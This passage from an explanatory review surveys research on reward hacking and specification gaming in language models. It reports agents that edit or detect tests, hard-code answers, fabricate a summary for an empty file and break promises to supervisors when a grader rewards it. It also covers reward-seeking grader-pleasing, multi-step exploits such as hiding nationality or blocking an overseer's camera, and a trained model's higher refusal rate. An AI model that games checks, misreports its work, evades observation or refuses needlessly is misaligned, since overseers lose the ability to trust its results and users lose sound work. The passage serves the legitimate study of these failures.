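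Agents also saw additional tests that combined features. These tests should help an agent that can build the combinations but has had no reward for doing so. They did help in the database task, where the gap fell from 35 to 9 points. But the gap grew by 25 points for the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks, which suggests that agents found the combinations hard to build.

A compiler that Claude wrote under human supervision is further evidence that the gap measures more than gaming. Its developers had tested it on a different set of more than 900 C programs and had not optimized it for SpecBench. It still had a gap of 14.5 points, passing 97.8 percent of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3 percent of the held-out ones. Most of the failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that gives three values to a function that takes two. So the gap helps estimate how much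 visible tests overstate a program's quality, but not how often agents exploit them.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoid this ambiguity by using tests that no program can pass while following the specification. They change a correct test so that it contradicts the specification, for example by requiring the answer 3 where the specification implies 2. They tell the agent not to modify the tests and to follow the specification over them, so any pass is a violation. Some agents edited the tests anyway. Others wrote code that detected a particular test, or redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded.

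In one environment in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a program earns full reward by passing the few examples in the prompt. *SimHack* counts the program as a hack only if it passes all of these examples and fails every other test, so a partly correct program does not count. One program that did count was supposed to calculate the number of ways to color a grid, but it returned memorized answers for the three example grids and zero for any other.

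### Comparisons that change only the model's size

A fair test of size keeps the model family, the training method and, ideally, the proxy the same. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the models to summarize Reddit posts, using three methods that learn directly from pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summaries beat the ones in the dataset.

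The smallest model did worst. Under the same settings, it moved much farther from its starting point in KL divergence, and its quality began to fall almost immediately. The largest model was less prone to overoptimization and showed little or none with one of the methods. The smallest model's learned preferences also depended more on summary length. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity relies on simple features like length, which can mislead it on unfamiliar text.

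However, the proxy changed along with the model. In these methods, the change in a summary's log probability serves as its implicit reward, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model. The better results could come from a better proxy, a better policy, or both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* avoided this problem by using separate reward models and found almost the same proxy gap for two policy sizes at equal KL.

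In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of model sizes with fixed reward rules. They trained Qwen3-VL models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward scored only the form of the answer and strongly favored refusal. Another also checked for keywords from a reference answer, and a third added a keyword check for evidence from the image. A much larger model judged what share of the answers showed reward hacking.

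| Parameters | Form only | Form and answer | Form, answer and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The rate of hacking fell with size under every reward, but most of the drop came below 8 billion parameters. Under the worst reward, the judge rated 54.9 percent of even the 32-billion-parameter model's answers worse after reinforcement learning than before. The rates in the table include bad answers that the model would have given before reinforcement learning, so larger models may have lower rates partly because they started out better.

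Under a more extreme reward, the effect of size depended on the training algorithm. The researchers gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and took away 1 point for anything else. With DAPO, the hacking rate fell from 67.2 percent at 2 billion parameters to 45.5 percent at 8 billion. It stayed at 67 to 68 percent with RLOO and between 48 and 53 percent with GRPO.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a different pattern in medical question answering. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, using a weak AI grader, GPT-4o-mini, to check each answer against a list of criteria. Three stronger models then checked the same answers. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that a policy had just started to get credit for and calculated the share that all three stronger graders rejected.

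The share of new credit that was undeserved began near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points at all three policy sizes. All three sizes reached similar scores from the weak grader, but the larger policies earned higher scores from the stronger graders, so their proxy gaps were smaller. Whether the larger policies gamed the proxy less therefore depends on whether gaming is measured by the proxy gap or by the rise in the undeserved share.

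A stronger grader made much more difference. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter policy with one, the share of new credit that was undeserved stayed between 15 and 21 percent, with no upward trend.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that larger and coding-specialized models are more vulnerable, but its evidence about size is weak. After reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter coding model exploited tests at a rate of 0.41, compared with 0.17 for a general 8-billion-parameter model. The two models are almost the same size and come from different generations of the Qwen family, so the difference is better evidence about their training than about capacity.

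In these controlled comparisons of language models, larger policies gamed their proxies about as much as smaller ones, or less. Pan and colleagues often found that larger networks gamed more, but their networks began with random weights. A larger pretrained language model is better able to fit the proxy, but it also usually starts out better at the intended task.

### How capacity can act both ways

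Capacity can make a model better at finding exploits and also better at doing the task as intended. Suppose that a model solves a problem honestly in a fraction h of its attempts and exploits the tests in a fraction e, that both earn full reward, and that all other attempts earn nothing. The share of rewarded attempts that are exploits is then

e/(e + h).

If a small model solves a task honestly in 10 percent of attempts and exploits the tests in 1 percent, about 9 percent of its rewarded attempts are exploits. If a larger model solves the task honestly in 40 percent of attempts and exploits the tests in 2 percent, it exploits them twice as often, but only about 5 percent of its rewarded attempts are exploits. Exploits make up a larger share of rewarded attempts in the larger model only if the exploit rate increases by a larger factor than the honest success rate.

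On a harder problem, exploits can make up a larger share of the rewarded attempts for the larger model. If h is 1 percent for the small model and 2 percent for the larger one, while e is 1 and 4 percent, that share rises from 50 to 67 percent. On an impossible problem h is zero, so every rewarded attempt is an exploit. This may be why stronger models look better on SpecBench, where skill can close the gap honestly, while more capable commercial models generally cheated more on ImpossibleBench, though some newer Claude models were exceptions.

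*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five commercial and open models, and most of them hacked more often on harder tasks. A more capable model may therefore hack less on a given task if it finds that task easier. But people also give more capable models harder tasks, which could cancel out the reduction.

Deng and colleagues suggest that honest and hacked answers compete in a similar way during training. When they ordered problems from easy to hard, hacking took over earlier than with many other orders. They think this may be because correct answers to the hard problems were rare and so competed less with the hacks. They also found that a model that hacked more at the start could take longer to reach a 50% hacking rate.

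Researchers built a simulator that tracks how the chances of a correct answer, a hack or another failure change for each problem during training. They fitted it to ten training runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then gave it a 4-billion-parameter model's starting rates for each outcome. Across eight training setups, it predicted when hacks would make up half of the larger model's answers with an average error of 11 percent. This suggests that the difference between the two sizes came largely from how often each model solved or exploited each problem before training, and less from how training changed those rates.

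Even so, a model that can find an exploit may not use it. Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same contradictory tests with different instructions. It cheated more than 85 percent of the time when told only to implement the specification and leave the tests alone, but 1 percent of the time when told to stop and explain any flawed tests instead of writing code to pass them. The change of instructions made no statistically significant difference to its performance on the original, solvable problems. It changed the model's propensity to cheat while the model's size and ability stayed the same.

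## What does more reinforcement learning change?

Further training can change how likely a model is to cheat without changing its size. New instructions can too, but the effect of training carries over to later prompts. If the number of reinforcement learning updates measures optimization power, models should game their tasks more as training continues, as Pan and colleagues' agent eventually did in Riverraid.

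Reasoning training is a common use of reinforcement learning. It teaches a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers, often by rewarding code that passes tests and correct answers to math problems.

### Before and after reasoning training

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users don't want, to test whether reasoning training increases gaming.

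| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding a link for rating the service more often from an angry customer than from a friendly one |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose file is empty |
| Email assistant | Telling the user to ignore an email about a rival email assistant more often than a similar email about another product |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
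| Easy programming problems | Passing every test, including one that requires a wrong answer |
| Hard programming problems | The same |
| Multiple choice, scores revealed | Choosing a wrong answer that the grader will supposedly score highly |
| Multiple choice, rewarded misconduct | Choosing a harmful action because it earns a high reward |

In the data entry setting, the researchers tell the model in the prompt that a check will confirm only that every task has an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the checking script and made up a summary of an article that didn't exist. All the commercial models that the researchers tested gamed at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and two Claude models least often.

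The researchers then tested four pairs of open models, each made up of a model and a version of it that had been trained further. Three pairs compare an ordinary model with a version that had been through reinforcement learning for reasoning: DeepSeek V3 with R1, Mistral Medium 3 with Magistral 1.2, and Qwen 2.5 32B with QwQ-32B. The fourth pair is two versions of OLMo 3. The earlier version had already been trained to imitate other models' written reasoning, and the later one added both reinforcement learning and training directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

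The later model gamed more in every pair. Gaming rose by 32 percent for OLMo, 56 percent for DeepSeek and as much as 170 percent among the four pairs. OLMo's smaller increase makes sense because its earlier version was trained to copy reasoning from two models that had already been through reinforcement learning. Averaged over the models, gaming rose in seven of the eight settings. The average increase was 301 percent in the three settings that the researchers class as coding (data entry and two sets of programming problems) and 43 percent in the other five.

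These are relative increases, so they depend heavily on the starting rate. If a model goes from gaming 5 percent of the time to 20 percent, that is a 300 percent increase. Going from 40 to 57 percent is only about a 43 percent increase, although the rise in percentage points is larger.

The concentration in coding has at least two possible causes. The models may have earned reward for similar exploits while training on code, or they may have learned a general style of reasoning that leads to exploits even if nobody rewarded one. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they had no access to the training environments of the commercial models they studied. They also had only two points per pair, before and after, so they couldn't tell whether gaming grew steadily or jumped at some stage.

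Longer reasoning at the time of use had a weaker effect. The researchers ran six commercial models at low and high reasoning effort (about 2,500 and 16,000 tokens for some of them). All six gamed more overall at high effort, but for three of them the error bars overlapped. Every model had at least one setting in which more effort reduced gaming. In the sales setting, for example, the Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales when they reasoned for longer, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more. With no reasoning at all, both Claude models gamed at least as much as they did at high effort. So it seems unlikely that reasoning training increases gaming only because it makes models write more before they act.

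### Ability or aim?

A model can game more often after training because it has become better at carrying out exploits, even if its propensity to use them has not increased. Suppose that before training a model can complete an exploit in 40 percent of attempts and uses it in half of those, for a gaming rate of 20 percent. If training enables it to complete the exploit every time, and it still uses it in half of the cases where it can, the gaming rate rises by 150 percent, to 50 percent.

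Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues noticed this problem in their results. Before reinforcement learning, models had more trouble making progress in complicated settings such as data entry, which also made them less able to fake an answer. Data entry counts as coding, so some of the large increase in the coding settings probably reflects greater ability. The multiple-choice settings are better evidence about the propensity to game the score, since picking the answer that scores highly takes almost no skill.

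Instructions help separate the two here, as they did with GPT-5. When the researchers told models not to record invalid sales, gaming in that setting fell to nearly zero, so the models had already been able to report honest figures. Similar instructions made less difference in the programming settings.

A change in propensity doesn't show what the model is aiming at. It may have learned a narrow habit, such as skipping difficult tests, without considering who checks them. Or it may work out what its grader rewards and do that, whatever it is. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. A reward-seeker doesn't necessarily game anything, because it will behave well wherever it thinks good behavior earns the reward.

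In one example, a user asked a model from late in a training run for a random odd number. A stray block of data next to the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

Models don't always write down such reasoning, and they may distrust claims in a prompt. So Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented news articles, academic papers and textbooks that treat a made-up fact as true.

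Suppose the documents imply that graders prefer list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, over ordinary loops. If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be trying to satisfy the grader. But it may also have inferred that users like comprehensions, or the documents may simply have brought them to mind. To rule out these explanations, the researchers set the grader against another party, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, and trained two copies of the model:

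- the first copy learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and the other party wants loops;
- the second copy learns that the grader rewards loops and the other party wants comprehensions.

They then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate of comprehensions in the second copy.

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that has a fixed habit of using comprehensions has a gap of zero, and one that follows the other party has a negative gap. Since both copies can write either style, a gap can't come from a difference in programming ability.

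### Successive checkpoints of one training run

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run. The run trained a version of OpenAI's o3 for capability and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints.

Training seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in particular. If later checkpoints were just better at absorbing the documents and acting on them, the gaps between other parties should have grown too. The researchers tested pairings without the grader, using the user, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European regulation, and those gaps stayed small and fairly flat.

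The researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool that it needs to complete its work. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports how often two checkpoints broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader believed to reward completing the task | Grader believed to reward honesty | Difference |
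|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the earlier one when it expected a reward for honesty, but less honest under the other belief. Averaged over both beliefs, promise-breaking rose by 16 points, from 32 to 48 percent, but the effect of the belief grew by 62 points. An evaluator who tested the model only when it expected a reward for honesty would have concluded that training had made it more honest.

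Measuring gaming only by how often it occurs can mislead. If a late checkpoint games less on a test because it correctly predicts what the test rewards, it may behave quite differently elsewhere.

The method also gave sensible results for models whose tendencies the researchers already knew. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each version sided most with the party it had learned to please. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had separately trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards. That version's average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less for a second reward hacker, based on Kimi K2.5, which Redwood had already judged to have learned hacking less thoroughly.

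The 33-point gap shows that a model can side with its grader quite often without any special training in reward hacking. The o3 checkpoints come from one run at one company, and safety training might have reduced their gaps. The method also does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal.

Højmark and colleagues cite related evidence from Anthropic, which monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes. But a model can be aware of a grader without doing what the grader rewards.

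### How training can strengthen a trait that nobody rewards

The o3 run didn't have to reward grader-pleasing as such for the tendency to spread. It was enough that attempts with this tendency scored better on average. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this process with an equation that George Price developed for evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 if an output shows some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The change in how often the trait appears is then

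Δ(rate of trait) = Cov(ω, s),

where the covariance is positive if the outputs that show the trait are the ones that became more likely. For instance, if 30 percent of a model's answers show the trait and an update makes these answers 1.2 times as likely on average, the rate rises to 36 percent. The grader never has to look for the trait. But if no output shows it to begin with, the covariance is zero and the trait can't spread.

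Soubki and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, using multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Across runs, the researchers varied how often the suggestion was right, and so how often deferring to it earned the reward. Every run had 100 updates and the same reward rule. When suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion on a separate set of questions.

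### Why variety may favor reward-seeking

A model can learn to score well without any idea of reward. At the extreme, it could memorize a good response to every situation in training. *Physics of RL*, a theoretical essay, asks when reinforcement learning would favor reward-seeking instead. *Physics of RL* divides attempts into those in which the model reasons about how to get reward and those in which it doesn't, so that its expected reward in each training environment is

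p × S + (1 − p) × L.

Here p is the probability of reward-seeking reasoning, S is the average reward when the model uses it, and L is the average reward when it doesn't. L is called the local skill because it comes from methods that work in one environment and may help little in others. Reward-seeking has an advantage as long as S is greater than L.

How much does the starting probability matter? Consider a simplified case with just these two strategies, where each update changes p by

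k(S − L) × p²(1 − p)²,

and k is a small constant that sets the speed of learning. While p is small, the factor p² makes progress very slow. Part of the reason is that training can learn the value of a strategy only from attempts that use it, and part is that the same push adds less probability to a rare strategy than to a common one. To a good approximation, each update lowers 1/p by k(S − L).

Meanwhile, practice improves the local skill, and the advantage of reward-seeking eventually disappears. Suppose k(S − L) sums to 100 over all the updates before this happens. If reward-seeking starts at one attempt in 50, it ends up in about 97 percent of attempts. If it starts at one in 1,000, the same rewards and amount of training raise it to only about one in 900. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this kind of effect "rich-get-richer", meaning that the solution a model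 learns can depend on which strategies it tries first.

Now suppose training uses several environments, and the habit of reward-seeking transfers completely between them while local skills don't transfer at all. The model has to learn the local skill from scratch in each new environment, so reward-seeking has a fresh advantage, worth another 100. The strategy that started at one in 1,000 reaches about 10 percent with ten environments and 99 percent with eleven. A strategy that starts at one in 10,000 needs about a hundred environments.

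The simulations in *Physics of RL* show a similar pattern. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs in order to win, and the relationship is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. The pattern also held when environments differed, provided that reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skills.

In the simplified case, adding environments also adds training, but variety can matter even if the total number of updates is fixed. When training divides the same updates among more environments, each local skill improves more slowly, and reward-seeking keeps its advantage for longer. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common.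 These measurements are meant to help researchers compare and test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

If variety matters in this way, two runs with the same number of updates could produce models with different aims. This would be a problem for any single scale of optimizer strength based on training steps, but support for the idea is mostly theoretical so far. The o3 checkpoints don't test it, because the researchers compared stages of one run rather than runs with different amounts of variety.

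*Physics of RL* unrealistically assumes that when a model gets better at a task without thinking about reward, it gets no better at the task when it does think about reward. A reader objected that the essay also ignores how much training different behaviors take to learn. If reward-seeking works only when the model has local skill, training may do better to improve that skill directly. The same reader noted that arithmetic is also useful in many environments, though it isn't reward-seeking. Varied training should favor all general skills, including the honest ones that developers want.

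Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training would favor about equally, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. Developers may be able to make the motivations they intend nearly as successful in training, for example with inoculation prompting, which asks the model to misbehave during training so that it is less likely to misbehave when not asked.

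### Reinforcement learning toward intended behavior

If training strengthens whatever correlates with reward, developers can try to make good behavior correlate with it. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They described 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model generate difficult conversations that call for them. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. In one, a user with a health blog asks whether a study the assistant cited earlier is real, and the criteria require the assistant to withdraw the claim and invent no new citations.

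The researchers trained two models with the same amount of compute. They trained one on only OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data, and for the other they replaced 5 percent of that data with the new conversations. The second model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations of safety and benefit, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It improved significantly, in the statistical sense, on 30 evaluations and declined significantly on three. It also hacked its rewards less on several tests and solved more real software problems, 30.5 percent compared with 23.4 percent.

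In a stricter test, the 5 percent consisted only of conversations about health, so none of the added data taught the model to leave programming tests alone. The model still scored 0.400 on a test of impossible coding tasks, compared with 0.136 for the model with standard training. A higher score means less reward hacking.

A further comparison shows that the reward made the difference. The researchers kept the original mix of new conversations and the same compute, but rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions instead of the intended traits. This produced no significant improvement over standard training on any of ten representative evaluations, while rewarding the intended traits produced significant improvements on seven. Counting training steps therefore measures how much training a model received, but not which behavior the training rewarded.

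This experiment shows that optimizing one proxy can reduce the gaming of others, but not that reinforcement learning is safe whenever the reward describes good behavior. The criteria for a good response are themselves a proxy, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that policies can learn to exploit a grader that applies such criteria. The comparison model also had the same amount of standard training, so the experiment doesn't establish that gaming fell below its level before reinforcement learning began.

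The new model refused 23.9 percent of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2 percent for the model with standard training, and 2.7 percent of everyday requests, compared with 1.5 percent. This added caution does not seem to fully explain its better results, because it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at questions that neither model refused.

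The model may have become a better judge of what evaluators want, which is harder to rule out. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeker may score well on alignment tests for this reason. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real use of OpenAI's products, which a model is less likely to recognize as a test. The new model did better on 14 of these, though by a smaller average of 3.6 points. A more direct check would give both models contrasting beliefs about their grader. If the new model kept its promises even when it believed the grader rewarded breaking them, its better scores would be much stronger evidence of a change in its aims.

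## Do more search and longer planning increase gaming?

People often use "more search" or "more planning" for any of three things that can vary independently: how many attempts a model makes, how long it reasons on each one, and how many steps of future reward its training counts. Developers can increase either of the first two to get higher scores from a trained model without changing it, while the third is changed through training. For example, a coding agent might write 100 programs and submit one that passes the tests, or it might write a single program after 20 pages of reasoning. Separately, its training might reward each action only for its immediate result, or also for everything that follows.

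### Resampling until something passes

In resampling, a model produces answers until one passes a checker, such as a set of unit tests. Best-of-n instead picks the answer with the highest score. Checkers can accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that unit tests can miss edge cases and that checkers for mathematics often recognize only some of the valid answers.

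Let p be the chance that an answer is correct, τ the chance that the checker accepts a correct answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt then produces an accepted, correct answer with probability a = τp, and an accepted answer of either kind with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of submitting a correct answer within N attempts as

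(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are correct, which doesn't depend on N. The second is the chance that at least one attempt passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. On a single task, more attempts therefore increase the chances of submitting a right answer and a wrong one by the same proportion.

The proportion can still change across a mixture of tasks. Suppose a model solves half of its tasks with probability 0.5 per attempt and the other half with probability 0.01. The checker accepts every correct program and 5 percent of wrong ones.

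| Attempts allowed | Correct program submitted | Wrong program submitted | Nothing passes | Share of submissions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 3.7% | 70.8% | 13% |
| 10 | 51.4% | 21.5% | 27.1% | 29% |
| 100 | 56.0% | 43.9% | 0.1% | 44% |

Nearly all the easy tasks get a passing program within a few attempts, so later submissions come mostly from the hard tasks, where 83 percent of passing programs are wrong. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit in this example is two attempts, even if computing is free.

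Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real models. At the time, many researchers hoped that repeated sampling would let weak models match strong ones. The study used two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, with the original unit tests as the checker and much larger sets of hidden tests to determine which passing programs were correct.

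On HumanEval, the share of submissions that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because the problems still unsolved after a few attempts were the hard ones. The increase was steep for the largest Llama 3.1 model and gradual for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models compared.

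Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed. For some of them, even the passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of attempts could match that accuracy. Since the share of passing programs that were wrong fell with greater ability but rose with more attempts, a single measure of strength that combines the two can't be used to predict whether it will rise or fall.

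Most of these passes look like ordinary coding mistakes rather than deliberate exploits. Stroebl and colleagues examined ten and found logical errors, unhandled edge cases and slow code. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. The original tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers. More search can therefore increase undeserved scores without making a model more inclined to cheat.

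Iyengar later tested the link with ability on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and a set of competition problems, and found that checkers accepted a larger share of wrong programs when a more capable model had written them. This is compatible with the earlier result, which concerned the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Suppose a weak model writes 80 wrong programs out of 100 and 5 percent of those pass, while a strong model writes 10 wrong programs out of 100 and 20 percent of those pass. If all correct programs pass, 4 of the weak model's 24 accepted programs are wrong, compared with 2 of the strong model's 92.

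Without tests, a developer might choose the model's most common answer. Given enough attempts, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters solved 98 percent of a set of mathematics problems at least once, but the accuracy of its most common answer stayed near 43 percent. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that the first figure is limited only by what the model can produce, while the second depends on whether its most common answer is right. Adding AI judges may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On another mathematics test, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges, according to Iyengar.

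### Search that builds on earlier attempts

Unlike independent attempts, a search that uses earlier results to choose what to try next can return to a flaw it has found. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) studied realistic bugs in checkers for mathematics, code and the structured commands that models send to software tools. Search and simple reinforcement learning exploited these bugs, producing behavior that earned high rewards but was seldom correct.

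Memory can have a similar effect without any training. In one experiment in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, three commercial models each played runs of ten games of Wordle, in which a player has a few guesses to find a secret five-letter word. The models remembered earlier games in the run and could open files, one of which contained the answer. They often played several games before they first read that file, but after that they almost always read it again.

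Extra attempts can therefore let a model discover an exploit, after which it games nearly every time. But feedback can also help an agent do the task properly. In SpecBench, more revisions by coding agents had no consistent effect on the gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests.

### Counting rewards further ahead

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that arrive later. It trains the action at step i to maximize the expected value of

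rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + rᵢ₊₂ + …,

often with later rewards counting for less. This is how a system learns to sacrifice a chess piece in order to win, but it can also teach a system to prepare an exploit several steps in advance.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested what happens when training counts only one step. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It trains each action to maximize

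rᵢ + approvalᵢ,

where the approval is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only from steps that look useful to the overseer in advance, not from how the plans turn out.

The researchers compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments built to contain multi-step exploits. In two of them, both methods used the same rewards, so they differed only in how many steps counted.

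- In a programming environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. An AI grader checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but very simple tests, which made them easy to pass with bad code.
- In a loan environment, the model summarized an application without mentioning nationality and then made a decision using only the summary. The correct decisions always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their finances only 70 percent of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.
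- In a small grid game called Camera Dropbox, an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole.

One-step optimization prevented all three exploits. The programming model earned less measured reward but did better on hidden, high-quality tests. It had tried multi-step exploits during training, but training gave it no incentive to repeat them. In the loan environment, changing an applicant's nationality no longer affected the decision, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reports that ordinary training on a neural network version of the grid game led to the exploit 91.5 percent of the time and the intended behavior 7.7 percent. MONA led to the intended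 behavior 99.9 percent of the time and never to the exploit.

These experiments are good evidence that a longer training horizon can by itself increase gaming. But they don't show how common such exploits are elsewhere, because the researchers designed each environment to contain one.

MONA doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step. A model in the programming environment could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer, and a chatbot could still flatter its user. An agent also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action.

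Gaming can return if approval depends on what happens later. In one version of the loan environment, a fixed copy of the model made the decision, and the summary's approval depended on whether that decision was right. Training still optimized only one step, but the reward for that step now contained information about the outcome, so the agent again learned to hide nationality.

MONA also keeps the agent from discovering good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. Ordinary reinforcement learning could find the move because winning at Go is what the designers wanted. For this reason, and because people could still catch most exploits by the systems of the time, the researchers did not recommend using MONA on those systems.

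How much performance the method loses depends on the quality of the approval. If the approval equals the exact future value under the best possible policy, one-step optimization produces a policy that is best in the long run. With worse approval in the grid game, agents with short horizons often failed the task and those with long horizons exploited the camera, but a horizon in between could still give good results. Heath replaced the exact approval with a learned model of it and saw no exploits, but the best run did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. That run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the agent may have had too little training.

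A longer horizon doesn't always lead to higher reward. For example, an agent might have to choose between a path with rewards of 1, −10 and then 100, and a path with rewards of −1, 10 and then −100. An agent that looks one step ahead chooses the first path and gets a total of 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead chooses the second and gets −91. An agent that looks three steps ahead chooses the first again. Farquhar and colleagues use a decision with the same totals to explain why they can't prove that each extra step of foresight makes optimization stronger. An agent can also set up a long exploit by accident if the setup brings high reward in the short run.

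### Reasoning for longer

A model can reason at length about one answer even if its training never rewarded long-term plans. In tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, more reasoning effort somewhat increased gaming overall but reduced it in some settings. If longer reasoning makes a model a stronger optimizer of a wrong goal, its failures should also become more consistent.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured consistency by giving a model the same task at least 30 times and splitting its error into two parts:

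error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the target, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. If the target is 10 and a model always answers 13, its bias² is 9 and its variance is 0. If it answers 7 half the time and 13 half the time, its bias² is 0 and its variance is 9. Both models have an average squared error of 9, but the first makes the same error every time. The researchers define error incoherence as variance divided by error, so it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

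Error incoherence was higher on tasks where models reasoned for longer or took more actions, in tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tests covered multiple-choice questions, real software problems and questions about safety.

Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the result. To control for this, the researchers split each model's answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The answers with more reasoning were about as accurate as the others, but their errors were much less consistent. This rules out a simple difference in difficulty between questions as the explanation, but the questions could still affect the result in other ways. For instance, a short argument might make only one of the wrong options look plausible, while longer arguments could support several.

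But deliberately giving models a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. So the finding doesn't mean that making a model reason for longer will make its errors less consistent.

Combining answers also made errors more consistent. Averaging E independent answers divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. If one answer has a bias² of 4 and a variance of 16, its error incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 80 percent. The average of 16 answers has a variance of 1, which lowers error incoherence to 20 percent. Averaging more answers can therefore reduce overall error while making the remaining errors more systematic.

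Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy.

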